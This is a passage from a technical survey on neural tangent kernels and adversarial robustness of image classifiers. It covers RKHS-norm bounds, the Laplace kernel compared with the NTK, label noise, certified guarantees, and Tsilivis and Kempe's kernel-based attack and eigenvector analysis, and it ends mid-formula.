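Bell and colleagues first computed the kernel for a ReLU network with one hidden layer that classified points in 100 dimensions into three classes. Each class had 1,000 points, scattered with standard deviation 1 around a centre. The centres differed only in their first two coordinates, which were (1, 4), (4, 1) and (5, 5). With 100 integration points per training step, the kernel machine reproduced the network's outputs to machine precision, as the theorem requires.

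The integration was harder for a convolutional network trained on MNIST. With one evaluation per training step, which amounts to treating training as gradient flow, the kernel's predictions did not match the network's. Bell and colleagues also tried 10 and 200 points per step, and needed the finer integration for an accurate match. Domingos had expected gradient flow to be a good approximation in practice because learning rates are small. It was not a good one for this network, so the gradient-flow kernel would have failed the fidelity test even on clean images.

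The exact formula also takes a lot of computation, because it requires the parameters from every training step and, at each step, the gradient of every class output for every training example. For example, with 100,000 parameters, ten classes and 60,000 training images, the gradients contain 60 billion numbers per step.

In the three-class problem, kernel values were not proportional to Euclidean distance. Bell and colleagues took the centre of each class as a test point and plotted its kernel value with every training point. Some training points, mostly near the decision boundaries, counted slightly more than others in their class. The factor $1-p$ accounts for this, because it is 0.01 for a point that the network classifies with 99% confidence and 0.5 for a point on the boundary between two classes.

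They then used the kernel in a Gaussian process, a method that predicts a value together with its uncertainty. In most directions, the uncertainty fell and the kernel values rose as the test point moved away from the training data. A Gaussian kernel instead falls to zero with distance, so the prediction returns to the constant $b$. There is some reason to expect kernel values to grow in ReLU networks, because doubling $x$ doubles the kernel value in the wide two-layer network above with ReLU activations, although the factor $1-p$ complicates this for log-probabilities.

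In his later dissertation, Bell generalised the exact path kernel and used it to detect unfamiliar inputs. He projected gradients onto the space spanned by the training gradients and compared their lengths for MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing images, which have the same format.

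## What kernel similarity predicts about small perturbations

The weights and kernel of a kernel machine together limit how much its output can differ between two inputs. Since a kernel is an inner product of feature vectors, the machine is a linear function of the features:

$$f(x) = b + w\cdot\varphi(x), \qquad w = \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i\,\varphi(x_i).$$

The constant $b$ cancels when we subtract the outputs at two inputs $x$ and $x'$. An inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

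$$|f(x)-f(x')| = |w\cdot(\varphi(x)-\varphi(x'))| \;\le\; \|w\|\;\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x')\|.$$

The length of $w$ is the RKHS norm of $f$, written $\|f\|_{\mathcal H}$. The other factor is the distance between the two inputs in feature space, or feature distance for short. Both follow from kernel values alone:

$$\|f\|_{\mathcal H}^2 = \alpha^\top G\,\alpha, \qquad \|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x')\|^2 = K(x,x)+K(x',x')-2K(x,x').$$

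An attacker must move the input's feature vector a distance of at least $|f(x)|/\|f\|_{\mathcal H}$ to bring the output from $f(x)$ to zero. A small perturbation can do this only if the norm is large compared with the output, the feature map magnifies small changes, or both. Multiplying $f$ by ten does not change this minimum distance, because the output and the norm both grow tenfold.

The inequality also holds for the exact path kernel, but not for Domingos's version, because his weights change with the test input and no single $w$ applies to both $x$ and $x'$.

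For the Gaussian machine with training points at 0, 1 and 3, the inequality implies that no perturbation smaller than 0.354 can change the label at $x=1.5$. The machine fits its labels exactly, so $G\alpha = y$ and the squared norm is $\alpha^\top y$ = 0.497 + 0.850 + 1.121 = 2.468, which makes the norm 1.571. The output at $x=1.5$ is 0.548, so changing the label takes a feature distance of at least 0.548/1.571 = 0.349. Under this kernel, two inputs a distance $r$ apart have a feature distance of $\sqrt{2-2e^{-r^2/2}}$, which reaches 0.349 at $r = 0.354$. The true distance to the boundary is 0.428.

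The upper bound here is fairly close to the true value, but it need not be in other cases. The two sides of the inequality are equal only if the change in features points along $w$. A feature space can have infinitely many dimensions, and the changes that real inputs produce may all point in other directions. A large upper bound is therefore consistent with fragility but does not prove it.

### How much the feature map magnifies small changes

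The Laplace kernel is $K = e^{-r}$, where $r$ is the distance between two inputs divided by a length scale. It starts to fall as soon as $r$ rises above 0, whereas the otherwise similar Gaussian kernel $e^{-r^2/2}$ is flat at very short distances. The table gives feature distances at length scale 1. Its last column is for the neural tangent kernel (NTK) of an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, with inputs of length 1 and the kernel scaled so that $K(x,x)=1$.

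| Distance between inputs | Gaussian | Laplace | ReLU NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.436 | 0.204 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.141 | 0.057 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.018 |

A small perturbation of size $r$ produces a feature distance of about $r$ under the Gaussian kernel and about $\sqrt{2r}$ under the Laplace kernel. Shrinking the perturbation by a factor of 100 shrinks the Laplace feature distance only by a factor of 10. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2020) places both kernels in one family, $e^{-c\|x-z\|^\gamma}$ with $0<\gamma\le2$. For small perturbations, the feature distance in this family grows as the power $\gamma/2$ of the input distance, so the ratio of feature distance to input distance stays bounded only for the Gaussian kernel, where $\gamma=2$.

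The limit depends on the length scale. With a length scale of 0.1, two inputs 0.1 apart have a Gaussian feature distance of 0.887, so a narrow Gaussian kernel can also magnify small changes. Many small pixel changes can also add up to a large input distance. In CIFAR-10, changing every pixel value by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74. At a length scale of 10, that gives a feature distance of 0.17 for the Gaussian kernel and 0.57 for the Laplace kernel.

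ReLU networks resemble the Laplace kernel in this respect. Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, studied the tangent kernel of the wide two-layer network, which for inputs of length 1 is

$$K(x,z) = \frac1\pi\Big[2u\,(\pi-\arccos u)+\sqrt{1-u^2}\Big], \qquad u = x\cdot z.$$

They proved that the kernel's feature map is not Lipschitz, so no constant limits the ratio of feature distance to input distance. The kernel's function space therefore contains arbitrarily steep functions of norm 1. A weaker limit does hold for inputs of length 1. If two such inputs are $d$ apart, their feature distance is at most $\sqrt d + 2d$.

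The square root comes from ReLU units switching on and off. The derivative of the output with respect to a unit's incoming weights contains the factor $\sigma'(u_j\cdot x)$, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. For two inputs at a small angle $\theta$, a random unit is on for one and off for the other with probability $\theta/\pi$. Each such unit contributes a difference that doesn't shrink as the inputs get closer, so the squared feature distance is proportional to $\theta$ and the feature distance to $\sqrt\theta$. The features from the last layer are the units' outputs, which change continuously with the input. If only that layer trains, the kernel has a Lipschitz feature map.

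Bietti and Mairal also compared the two kinds of training for convolutional networks with two hidden layers, using handwritten digits and slightly deformed copies of them. The feature distance grew faster with the deformation when all layers were trained. The benefit of this extra roughness is that the kernel for full training can represent less smooth functions.

Deeper networks magnify small changes more. Chen and Xu (2020), in *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS*, proved that for inputs of length 1, the ReLU NTK of any depth and the Laplace kernel have identical function spaces. Their expansion of the NTK near identical inputs implies a feature distance of about $\sqrt{kd/\pi}$ for $k$ hidden layers, with $K(x,x)$ again scaled to 1. At very short distances, a network with six or seven hidden layers therefore magnifies changes about as much as a Laplace kernel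 with length scale 1.

Smooth activation functions remove the square root. Bietti and Mairal calculated that for softplus, $\ln(1+e^u)$, which looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner, the feature distance is at most about 1.75 times the input distance. This constant must grow without limit as the corner sharpens and softplus approaches ReLU.

The results above concern infinitely wide networks. The tangent features of a finite ReLU network jump whenever a perturbation switches a unit on or off, although the network's output changes continuously. Bietti and Mairal pointed out that finite networks and their linear approximations do not belong to the function space of the limiting kernel. They suggested that this mismatch may be a source of adversarial instability, but did not test the idea.

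### Why fitting noisy labels raises the norm

The inequality also gives a lower bound on the norm. If two training inputs have the labels +1 and −1, a machine that fits both must change its output by 2 between them, so its norm is at least 2 divided by their feature distance. For inputs 0.1 apart, the minimum is 20 for the Gaussian kernel and 4.6 for the Laplace kernel. For inputs 0.01 apart, it is 200 and 14. A machine with the Gaussian kernel's smoother features can therefore still change its output suddenly to fit the training labels, but it needs a larger norm than one with the Laplace kernel.

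Noisy labels create many such pairs. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, proved a lower bound for Gaussian kernels on the assumption that the inputs do not fully determine the labels. With high probability, any function that classifies all $n$ training examples correctly, and a fixed share of them by at least some margin, satisfies

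$$\|f\|_{\mathcal H} > A\,e^{B n^{1/d}},$$

where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $A$ and $B$ are positive constants that depend on the margin. The exponent grows very slowly when $d$ is large. With 50 dimensions, raising $n$ from a thousand to a million takes $n^{1/d}$ only from 1.15 to 1.32, so for images the theorem alone gives little reason to expect a fast-growing norm.

Belkin and colleagues generated points in 50 dimensions whose two classes were far apart in the first coordinate, then replaced 1% of the labels with random ones. The norm of the fitted Gaussian kernel machines rose more than tenfold, while their test error stayed close to the lowest possible. When the classes overlapped from the start, extra label noise hardly changed the norm. The same pattern appeared in real data, where random labels on 1% of the examples raised the norm considerably on MNIST, but even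 10% made little difference on TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech whose sounds are already hard to tell apart.

They also counted how many epochs (passes through the training data) each kernel machine needed to classify every training example correctly. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Data | Laplace, true labels | Laplace, random labels | Gaussian, true labels | Gaussian, random labels |
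|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 7 | 20 | 873 |
| SVHN | 8 | 21 | 46 | 1,066 |
| TIMIT | 3 | 4 | 7 | 22 |

The Laplace machines took at most 2.6 times as long to fit random labels as true ones, while the Gaussian machines took up to 44 times as long. Earlier experiments had found a factor of about three for ReLU networks, which again puts them closer to the Laplace kernel. The difference between the kernels is consistent with the calculation for pairs of inputs, where the Gaussian kernel needs a much larger norm to separate close neighbours. More generally, labels require the largest norm when they vary along eigenvectors of the Gram matrix with small eigenvalues.

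Label noise weakens the guarantee from the inequality without necessarily making these machines fragile. If the norm grows tenfold and the output stays the same, the guaranteed feature distance falls to a tenth. But the norm is one number for the whole function, and the steep parts may all lie around the mislabelled examples. According to *Fit without fear* (2021), Laplace machines that fitted every label exactly stayed very close to the lowest possible test error even when 80% of the data were corrupted. Their output was evidently right at most test points despite the steep parts. Belkin and colleagues measured only clean error, so their results don't show how far those test points were from the decision boundary.

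### Turning the inequality into guarantees

A better guarantee looks only at the neighbourhood of the input. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, used the fact that a differentiable function cannot change faster than its largest gradient along the way. Let $f_c$ be the score of the predicted class. For any radius $R$, no perturbation with $\|\delta\|_p$ below

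$$\min\left\{R,\;\min_{j\neq c}\frac{f_c(x)-f_j(x)}{\max_{\|z-x\|_p\le R}\|\nabla f_c(z)-\nabla f_j(z)\|_q}\right\}, \qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1,$$

can change the predicted class. One may then choose the $R$ that gives the largest value. The fraction is the first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary, except that it uses the largest gradient within the radius instead of the gradient at $x$. This turns an estimate that can be too long into a distance that is certainly safe. For linear classifiers, whose gradients are constant, the guaranteed distance is exactly the distance to the boundary.

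The table compares the two kinds of guarantee on the three-point example. It adds a Laplace machine with length scale 1 and the same training points and labels, again evaluated at $x=1.5$.

| | Gaussian kernel | Laplace kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.548 | 0.443 |
| RKHS norm | 1.571 | 1.666 |
| Safe distance from the RKHS norm | 0.354 | 0.036 |
| Safe distance from the sum of absolute weights | 0.366 | 0.160 |
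| Safe distance from the largest slope nearby | 0.409 | 0.371 |
| True distance to the boundary | 0.428 | 0.500 |

The Laplace machine's boundary is farther away than the Gaussian machine's, even though the Laplace machine looks about ten times as fragile when judged by the norm. Some functions of this norm in the Laplace function space could change sign within a distance of 0.036, but the fitted machine is not one of them. Ranking the two kernels therefore requires attacking trained machines.

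The row for the weights uses the steepest slope of a single kernel function $K(\cdot,x_i)$, which is 1 for the Laplace kernel and 0.607 for the Gaussian. The slope of the machine is at most this number times $\sum_i|\alpha_i|$. For the ReLU NTK, *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs* (2021) shows that $K(\cdot,z)$ is locally Lipschitz for a fixed $z$, and presents this as a contradiction of Bietti and Mairal's result. Their result concerns the feature map, and both are true. The Laplace kernel shows the same difference, since $e^{-\|x-z\|}$ never has a slope steeper than 1 for a fixed $z$, although the feature distance grows as a square root. A machine with a given finite set of weights therefore has a limited slope, but the RKHS norm alone does not limit it.

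Computing the local guarantee is harder with thousands of training points in many dimensions. The squared gradient of a Gaussian machine is a sum over all pairs of training points, and Hein and Andriushchenko bounded each pair separately. They considered the result non-trivial but "not very tight", since the worst cases for different pairs cannot all occur at the same input. Chen and colleagues' certificates for the NTK have the same weakness. Even so, Hein and Andriushchenko's local bounds on the slope were up to eight times smaller than Szegedy and colleagues' global bounds.

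Hein and Andriushchenko also gave a reason why global measures mislead. An ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes abruptly between classes. Its steepest slope is very large, but occurs only where the class really changes. So a classifier can be robust and still have a large RKHS norm.

### Penalties for networks

If the norm limits how much the output can change, penalising it during training should help. Bietti, Mialon and colleagues (2018) tried this with convolutional networks in *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks*. They used a fixed kernel, built up layer by layer, rather than the tangent kernel. Its function space contains a close copy of the network with slightly smoothed ReLUs. Its feature map never increases distances, so $|f(x+\delta)-f(x)| \le \|f\|_{\mathcal H}\|\delta\|_2$, and a small perturbation can change the output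 of $f$ a lot only if the norm of $f$ is large.

Nobody can compute this norm exactly for a deep network, so they used bounds on it. The norm is at least the largest output change that any perturbation of length 1 can cause, and at least the length of the largest input gradient. It is at most an increasing function of the layers' spectral norms, where a layer's spectral norm is the most it can stretch a vector. The adversarial training loss is never higher than the loss with a norm penalty of strength $\varepsilon$, because a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ in feature space contains the feature vectors of all images perturbed by at most $\varepsilon$, along with many that no image produces.

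When training data were scarce, the penalties improved the clean test accuracy of VGG-11, an 11-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. The usual method is weight decay, which penalizes the size of the parameters.

| Training method | 1,000 images | 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 43.95% | 58.56% |
| Penalty on the largest output change | 45.07% | 61.45% |
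| Penalty on the largest input gradient | 46.37% | 60.17% |
| Limit on spectral norms | 46.70% | 63.81% |
| Adversarial training ($\ell_2$) | 44.40% | 58.98% |
| Adversarial training and limit on spectral norms | 46.66% | 64.50% |

The results under attack, for the same architecture trained on CIFAR-10 with augmentation, supported the norm less as an explanation. Limiting the spectral norms did not make networks robust by itself, though it helped when combined with adversarial training. When Bietti and colleagues strengthened adversarial training, the largest output change they could find fell while the product of the spectral norms rose. They took this as a sign that adversarially trained networks may have large RKHS norms and be stable only near the training data, though that stability was enough to protect many test images.

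In these experiments, the upper bound on the norm fails both the contrast test and the intervention test. This does not quite rule out the norm itself, because the bound is a product over eleven layers and can be far above the true value. The lower bound fell as robustness rose, but it measures how much an attack can change the output, which is nearly what we want to explain.

### Kernel classifiers that average instead of fitting

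There is one kind of kernel classifier for which robustness does follow from having enough data. A local-averaging classifier takes a vote among the training labels, weighted by similarity:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n w_i(x)\,y_i, \qquad w_i(x) = \frac{K(\|x-x_i\|/h)}{\sum_j K(\|x-x_j\|/h)},$$

where the bandwidth $h$ is the length scale. The weights are never negative, sum to 1 and do not depend on the labels. A fitted machine instead solves $G\alpha=y$, and its weights can be large and of either sign. Suppose ten training inputs lie almost on top of each other and one has the wrong label. The average comes out at about 0.8 in favour of the majority, whereas the fitted machine has to swing to the wrong label and back within a tiny distance.

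Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, asked when such averages become as robust as possible. Their ideal classifier gives each input the label of the nearest region in which that label is the more likely one. It has the highest possible accuracy, and no equally accurate classifier has a larger safe region around every input. With growing data, the average approaches this ideal under four conditions:

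- $K$ decreases with distance and has a finite integral over the input space.
- The bandwidth $h_n$ goes to zero, but slowly enough that $n h_n^d$ goes to infinity.
- For every $c>1$, $K(cr)/K(r)$ goes to zero as $r$ grows.
- For every distance $r$, $n K(r/h_n)/\log n$ goes to infinity.

The condition on $K(cr)/K(r)$ ensures that nearby examples eventually outweigh more distant ones of the other class. A kernel that decays like a power of the distance violates it, because a training point twice as far away always keeps a fixed fraction of the weight. The last condition prevents any single example, which might be mislabelled, from dominating the vote anywhere. These conditions are stricter than accuracy alone requires, because a robust classifier has to be right throughout a region, not only at typical inputs. Similarly, for voting among the $k$ nearest neighbours, $k$ must grow faster than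 $\log n$.

The Gaussian and Laplace kernels both satisfy the conditions on $K$, despite their very different feature distances. The conditions depend on how fast the kernel decays at long range, so the sharp peak of the Laplace kernel doesn't matter. However, meeting them takes a very large amount of data. For the Laplace kernel, the last condition requires the bandwidth to shrink more slowly than $1/\log n$, and halving $1/\log n$ requires squaring the number of examples, for example from a thousand to a million.

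Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested the theorem on artificial data made of overlaid circles, with 20% of the labels wrong, so no classifier could exceed 80% accuracy. As the training set grew, the Laplace kernel approached 80% even when every point in a region around the test input had to be classified correctly. A kernel with polynomial decay was about as accurate on clean inputs, but its robustness did not converge, and it did worse with larger regions. These results agree with the theory, but the test was small, with three trials of 20 points each.

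The theorem does not cover fitted kernel machines, whose weights depend on the labels. An infinitely wide network trained to zero squared loss is one of these machines, so more training data will not necessarily make it robust in the same way.

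## The view that fragility lies in the weak directions of the kernel

A kernel machine needs a large RKHS norm to fit labels that vary along eigenvectors of the Gram matrix with small eigenvalues. It has to amplify small differences along these weak directions, which makes them a plausible cause of adversarial examples. The most detailed case for this view is Tsilivis and Kempe's *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022). They used the NTK to compute adversarial examples for wide networks, then split the kernel's prediction into one part for each eigenvector and measured how robust each part was to an attack.

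### An attack that needs no trained network

The exact solution for infinitely wide networks under squared loss also gives the output before training is complete. If the output starts at zero, then after time $t$ it is

$$f_t(x) = k(x)^\top G^{-1}\big(I-e^{-Gt}\big)\,y,$$

where $G$ is the Gram matrix, $y$ is the vector of training labels and $k(x)$ is the vector of kernel values between $x$ and the training examples. Only $k(x)$ depends on the input, so the input gradient is a weighted sum of kernel gradients:

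$$\nabla_x f_t(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n \beta_i(t)\,\nabla_x K(x,x_i), \qquad \beta(t) = G^{-1}\big(I-e^{-Gt}\big)\,y.$$

Tsilivis and Kempe turned the output into a probability with the sigmoid function and attacked the cross-entropy loss. For an input with correct label $c=\pm1$, this loss is $\ln(1+e^{-c f_t(x)})$, and its gradient is

$$-\frac{c}{1+e^{c f_t(x)}}\,\nabla_x f_t(x).$$

The denominator is always positive, so it does not affect the signs, and the fast gradient sign method gives

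$$x' = x - c\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x f_t(x)\big).$$

An attacker can compute this from the architecture, the labelled training data and the length of training, without the trained weights or any queries to the network. For a fully trained network, $t$ goes to infinity and $\beta$ becomes $G^{-1}y$, the usual weights of a kernel machine. In the Gaussian example with training points at 0, 1 and 3, the slope at $x=1.5$ is −1.163. If the correct label there is +1, the attack adds $\varepsilon$ to $x$ and succeeds once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.428, the distance to the boundary.

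Tsilivis and Kempe tested the attack on networks of the form

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\max(w_j\cdot x,\,0).$$

They set each $a_j$ to +1 or −1 at random and trained only the $w_j$. The limiting kernel is then

$$K(x,z) = \Big(\frac12-\frac{\theta}{2\pi}\Big)\,x\cdot z,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two inputs. The factor in brackets is the probability that a random unit is on for both.

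Tsilivis and Kempe trained networks to recognise all ten MNIST digits and to tell cars from planes in CIFAR-10, using 5,000 training images for each task. The networks had 1,000 or 10,000 hidden units and trained for 100,000 epochs with a small learning rate, which kept them close to the kernel regime. Adversarial perturbations were limited to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. To compare a network with the kernel at the same stage of training, they subtracted the network's initial output and matched the two time scales at epoch 1,000.

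They compared the loss gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They describe the alignment as very strong throughout training on both tasks. On MNIST, the plotted similarities lie between about 0.7 and 1. The kernel's perturbations lowered the networks' accuracy about as much as the networks' own one-step attack did. Robust accuracy eventually fell to 0% on cars and planes, and on MNIST it was below about 2% from roughly the hundredth epoch on.

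Even a cosine similarity of 0.7 between the kernel's gradient and the network's gives a strong attack. If the entries of the two gradients behave like correlated normal variables, a step along the signs of the kernel's gradient has on average 70% of the first-order effect of an equal step along the signs of the network's gradient. The kernel attack at a budget of 0.3 would then do about as much damage as an attack using the network's gradient at 0.21. A random direction in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 with the network's gradient.

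The large budget makes the accuracy results on MNIST less impressive. Goodfellow and colleagues had already caused 99.9% error in a linear classifier with a budget of 0.25, so at 0.3 even a rough estimate of the gradient might have been enough. Tsilivis and Kempe compared the kernel's perturbations with the network's own but not with those from an unrelated classifier, so the transfer is only weak evidence for the kernel in particular.

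The gradients are better evidence. Networks with different random initializations had nearly the same loss gradients, which clustered around the kernel's. This helps explain why adversarial examples transfer between wide networks with the same architecture and training data, since these networks compute nearly the same function. Szegedy and colleagues had also found transfer between different architectures, which needs a further argument. Tsilivis and Kempe suggested that the kernels of fully connected networks of different depths might be similar enough for examples to transfer, since each kernel is a fairly simple function of the kernel for a network with one layer fewer.

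For wide networks in the kernel regime, the NTK does well on the tests of fidelity and prediction. It gives nearly the right gradients on the images tested, even before the network is trained. But the experiment covered only networks with one trained layer, on two easy tasks, with a single-step attack. Tsilivis and Kempe called for a fuller study across architectures, kernels and data sets.

### Splitting the prediction by eigenvector

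The formula for the attack does not yet show which property of the kernel makes it succeed. For this, Tsilivis and Kempe turned to the eigenvectors of the Gram matrix. If $v_i$ are its eigenvectors, with length 1, and $\lambda_i$ its eigenvalues, the prediction of a fully trained machine is

$$f_\infty(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n f^{(i)}(x), \qquad f^{(i)}(x) = \frac{\big(k(x)\cdot v_i\big)\,\big(v_i\cdot y\big)}{\lambda_i}.$$

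Tsilivis and Kempe call each function $f^{(i)}$ a feature. It depends on the input only through the projection $k(x)\cdot v_i$. The number $v_i\cdot y$ measures how strongly the training labels vary along the eigenvector $v_i$. The input gradient is the sum of the features' gradients, so an attacker's perturbation depends on all the features.

The weak directions are suspect because of the division by $\lambda_i$. Suppose that $v_i\cdot y = 1$ and that a perturbation changes the projection by 0.01. With an eigenvalue of 10, the output changes by 0.01/10 = 0.001. With an eigenvalue of 0.01, it changes by 0.01/0.01 = 1, which is enough to move an output of +1 to the decision boundary.

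This comparison exaggerates the difference, because it is harder to change the projection onto a weak eigenvector. The projection is an inner product in feature space:

$$k(x)\cdot v_i = \varphi(x)\cdot\sum_{j=1}^n v_{ij}\,\varphi(x_j).$$

The sum on the right is a vector of length $\sqrt{v_i^\top G\,v_i} = \sqrt{\lambda_i}$. A perturbation that moves the input by a distance $d$ in feature space therefore changes the projection by at most $\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,d$. After the division by $\lambda_i$, the output changes by at most $|v_i\cdot y|\,d/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$. The table gives the results for the two eigenvalues, again with $v_i\cdot y=1$.

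| | $\lambda_i = 10$ | $\lambda_i = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output change if the projection changes by 0.01 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Smallest feature distance that can change the projection by 0.01 | 0.0032 | 0.1 |
| Largest output change per unit of feature distance | 0.32 | 10 |
| Training time until the network has learned half of the feature | 0.069 | 69 |

For the same feature distance, the weak direction can still change the output about 32 times as much as the strong one, though not 1,000 times. The formula also connects the weak directions to the RKHS norm, since $\|f\|_{\mathcal H}^2 = \sum_i (v_i\cdot y)^2/\lambda_i$. A small eigenvalue can add a lot to the norm, but only if the label vector has a component along its eigenvector.

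Weak directions don't produce unusually large features on the training examples. The projection of training example $x_j$ onto $v_i$ is $\lambda_i v_{ij}$, so the eigenvalue cancels and the feature is $v_{ij}(v_i\cdot y)$. Problems arise if a small perturbation can push a projection far outside its range on the training data. Whether this is possible depends on the kernel and the data, so the formula alone doesn't establish that weak directions cause fragility.

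The Gaussian machine with training points at 0, 1 and 3 is a case where they don't. Here is its prediction at $x=1.5$, split by eigenvector.

| Eigenvalue | $v_i\cdot y$ | Part of the output | Part of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.624 | 1.229 | 0.681 | −0.429 |
| 0.995 | 1.210 | −0.282 | −0.715 |
| 0.381 | −0.159 | 0.148 | −0.019 |

The parts add up to the output of 0.548 and the slope of −1.163, apart from rounding. The weakest eigenvector supplies less than 2% of the slope, so an attacker gains almost nothing from it. This eigenvector is roughly the difference between the training points at 0 and 1, the closest pair. They have the same label, so its $v_i\cdot y$ is small. If the point at 1 had the label −1 instead, $v_i\cdot y$ would be 1.257 and the eigenvector's part of the output would be about eight times as large at every input. Weak directions therefore matter most when similar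 training examples have different labels, which is also when the norm is large.

Before training is complete, each feature carries a further factor $1-e^{-\lambda_i t}$. Since $(1-e^{-\lambda t})/\lambda$ is never larger than $t$, stopping early limits how much the machine can amplify any direction. At $t=1$, a network has learned almost all of a feature with eigenvalue 10 but only 1% of a feature with eigenvalue 0.01. Tsilivis and Kempe used this to explain why networks become more accurate but less robust as training continues. On cars and planes, the fall in robust accuracy during training fits the explanation. But on MNIST, robust accuracy was near zero after about 100 of the 100,000 epochs, before the networks could fit the weakest directions. The directions that a network learns first were apparently enough to make it fragile at a budget as large as 0.3.

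### Which features withstand an attack

To find out whether the weak features are in fact the fragile ones, Tsilivis and Kempe treated each feature as a classifier in its own right. For two classes, they defined the usefulness and the robustness of a feature $g$ as

$$\Pr\{\mathrm{sign}\,g(x) = y\} \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr\{\mathrm{sign}\,g(x+\delta)=y \text{ for every } \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\},$$

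where $y$ is now the correct label of $x$. A feature counts as useful if it is right more often than a constant guess of the commonest label. It is useful but non-robust if it also has a robustness close to zero. Earlier work had looked for such features in the data, whereas this definition finds them in the kernel.

Tsilivis and Kempe computed the features for the NTKs of fully connected networks with one to five layers and convolutional networks with one or two layers. For each kernel, they used 10,000 training images and examined the eigenvectors with the 100 largest eigenvalues. They measured each feature's usefulness on separate images and its robustness under a one-step attack. The robustness figures are upper bounds, because a stronger attack might have lowered some of them.

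Features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, for both data sets and all the kernels. Many features with smaller eigenvalues still predicted the label better than chance but failed under attack. The top features looked similar across architectures, and Tsilivis and Kempe could interpret some of them by plotting their gradients. For a picture of a car, the fourth feature seemed to represent the dominant colour and the fifth to pick out horizontal edges. The gradients of the non-robust features looked like random noise.

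The division by $\lambda_i$ does not by itself explain this result, because a feature's prediction for two classes is its sign, and dividing by a positive number leaves the sign unchanged. An attack on a single feature succeeds only if it changes the sign of the projection $k(x)\cdot v_i$, however strongly the machine amplifies that projection. The measurements add evidence, which the formula does not provide, that small perturbations can change weak projections by a large amount relative to their usual size. Tsilivis and Kempe connect this with the shapes of the eigenvectors. Those with large eigenvalues tend to correspond to functions that vary slowly across the input space, and those with smaller eigenvalues to functions that vary quickly.

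The MNIST results are harder to interpret and less informative than those for cars against planes, because no single feature can recognise all ten digits. With ten classes, $v_i\cdot y$ is a fixed list of ten numbers, one per class, which the feature multiplies by the projection. The feature therefore predicts the class with the highest number when the projection is positive and the class with the lowest when it is negative. Since it can predict only two of the ten digits, its accuracy is at most about 20%, compared with 10% for guessing.

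The ranking also covers only the 100 largest of 10,000 eigenvalues, so it leaves out the weakest directions, which the machine amplifies most. The first 100 features include both robust and fragile ones. Robustness tends to decline as the eigenvalues get smaller, but no eigenvalue separates the two groups.

### Keeping only the robust features

If fragile features cause adversarial examples, removing those features should produce a robust classifier. Tsilivis and Kempe also tested this. They ranked the features by measured robustness and kept the $r$ most robust, with their original eigenvalues. They then attacked the resulting kernel machine with one-step and ten-step attacks, and tested it on adversarial examples made for the full machine.

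On cars and planes, the filtered machines gained some robustness, and an intermediate number of features worked best. On MNIST, Tsilivis and Kempe could not reach a worthwhile accuracy without losing the added robustness. The filtered machines they plotted used at most about 30 features, and none had a clean accuracy much above 85% on either task. Tsilivis and Kempe concluded that the robust features of ordinary models are probably not enough for robust classification, and that training on attacked images, or something like it, is necessary.

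One difficulty is that several robust features can add up to a fragile classifier. Suppose the correct label is +1, five features have the values +1, +1, +1, −1 and −1 at some input, and an attack can change each of them by at most 0.4. No attack can change the sign of any single feature. But the features sum to 1, and lowering all five by 0.4 at once reduces the sum to −1. Measuring robustness one feature at a time does not detect this. The difficulty is probably worse with ten classes, since telling ten digits apart takes many more features than telling cars from planes.

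Among Tsilivis and Kempe's experiments on fixed kernels, this one is the closest to an intervention test. It keeps the strong directions and removes the rest, so the weak-direction view predicts that robustness should rise without much loss of accuracy. The selection even favoured that view, because Tsilivis and Kempe chose features by their measured robustness instead of by eigenvalue, which only tends to correlate with robustness. The gain on the two-class task is some evidence that weak directions contribute to fragility, but the failure on MNIST counts against the stronger claim that they are its only source. Tsilivis and Kempe also tracked the kernel of deeper networks during adversarial training, where the features themselves change.

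### Near-zero Mercer eigenvalues

El Harzli and Cuenca Grau (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks as Near-Zero Eigenvalues in the Empirical Kernel of Neural Networks*, also connect adversarial examples with small eigenvalues, but of a different kind. They characterise adversarial examples as inputs that produce near-zero Mercer eigenvalues in the empirical kernel of a trained network, and prove this for networks that fit their training data exactly, under mild assumptions about the architecture.

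Mercer's theorem expands a kernel as

$$K(x,z) = \sum_i \mu_i\,\psi_i(x)\,\psi_i(z), \qquad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\psi_i(x)\,\psi_i(x)\big]=1, \quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\psi_i(x)\,\psi_j(x)\big]=0 \;\text{ for } i\neq j,$$

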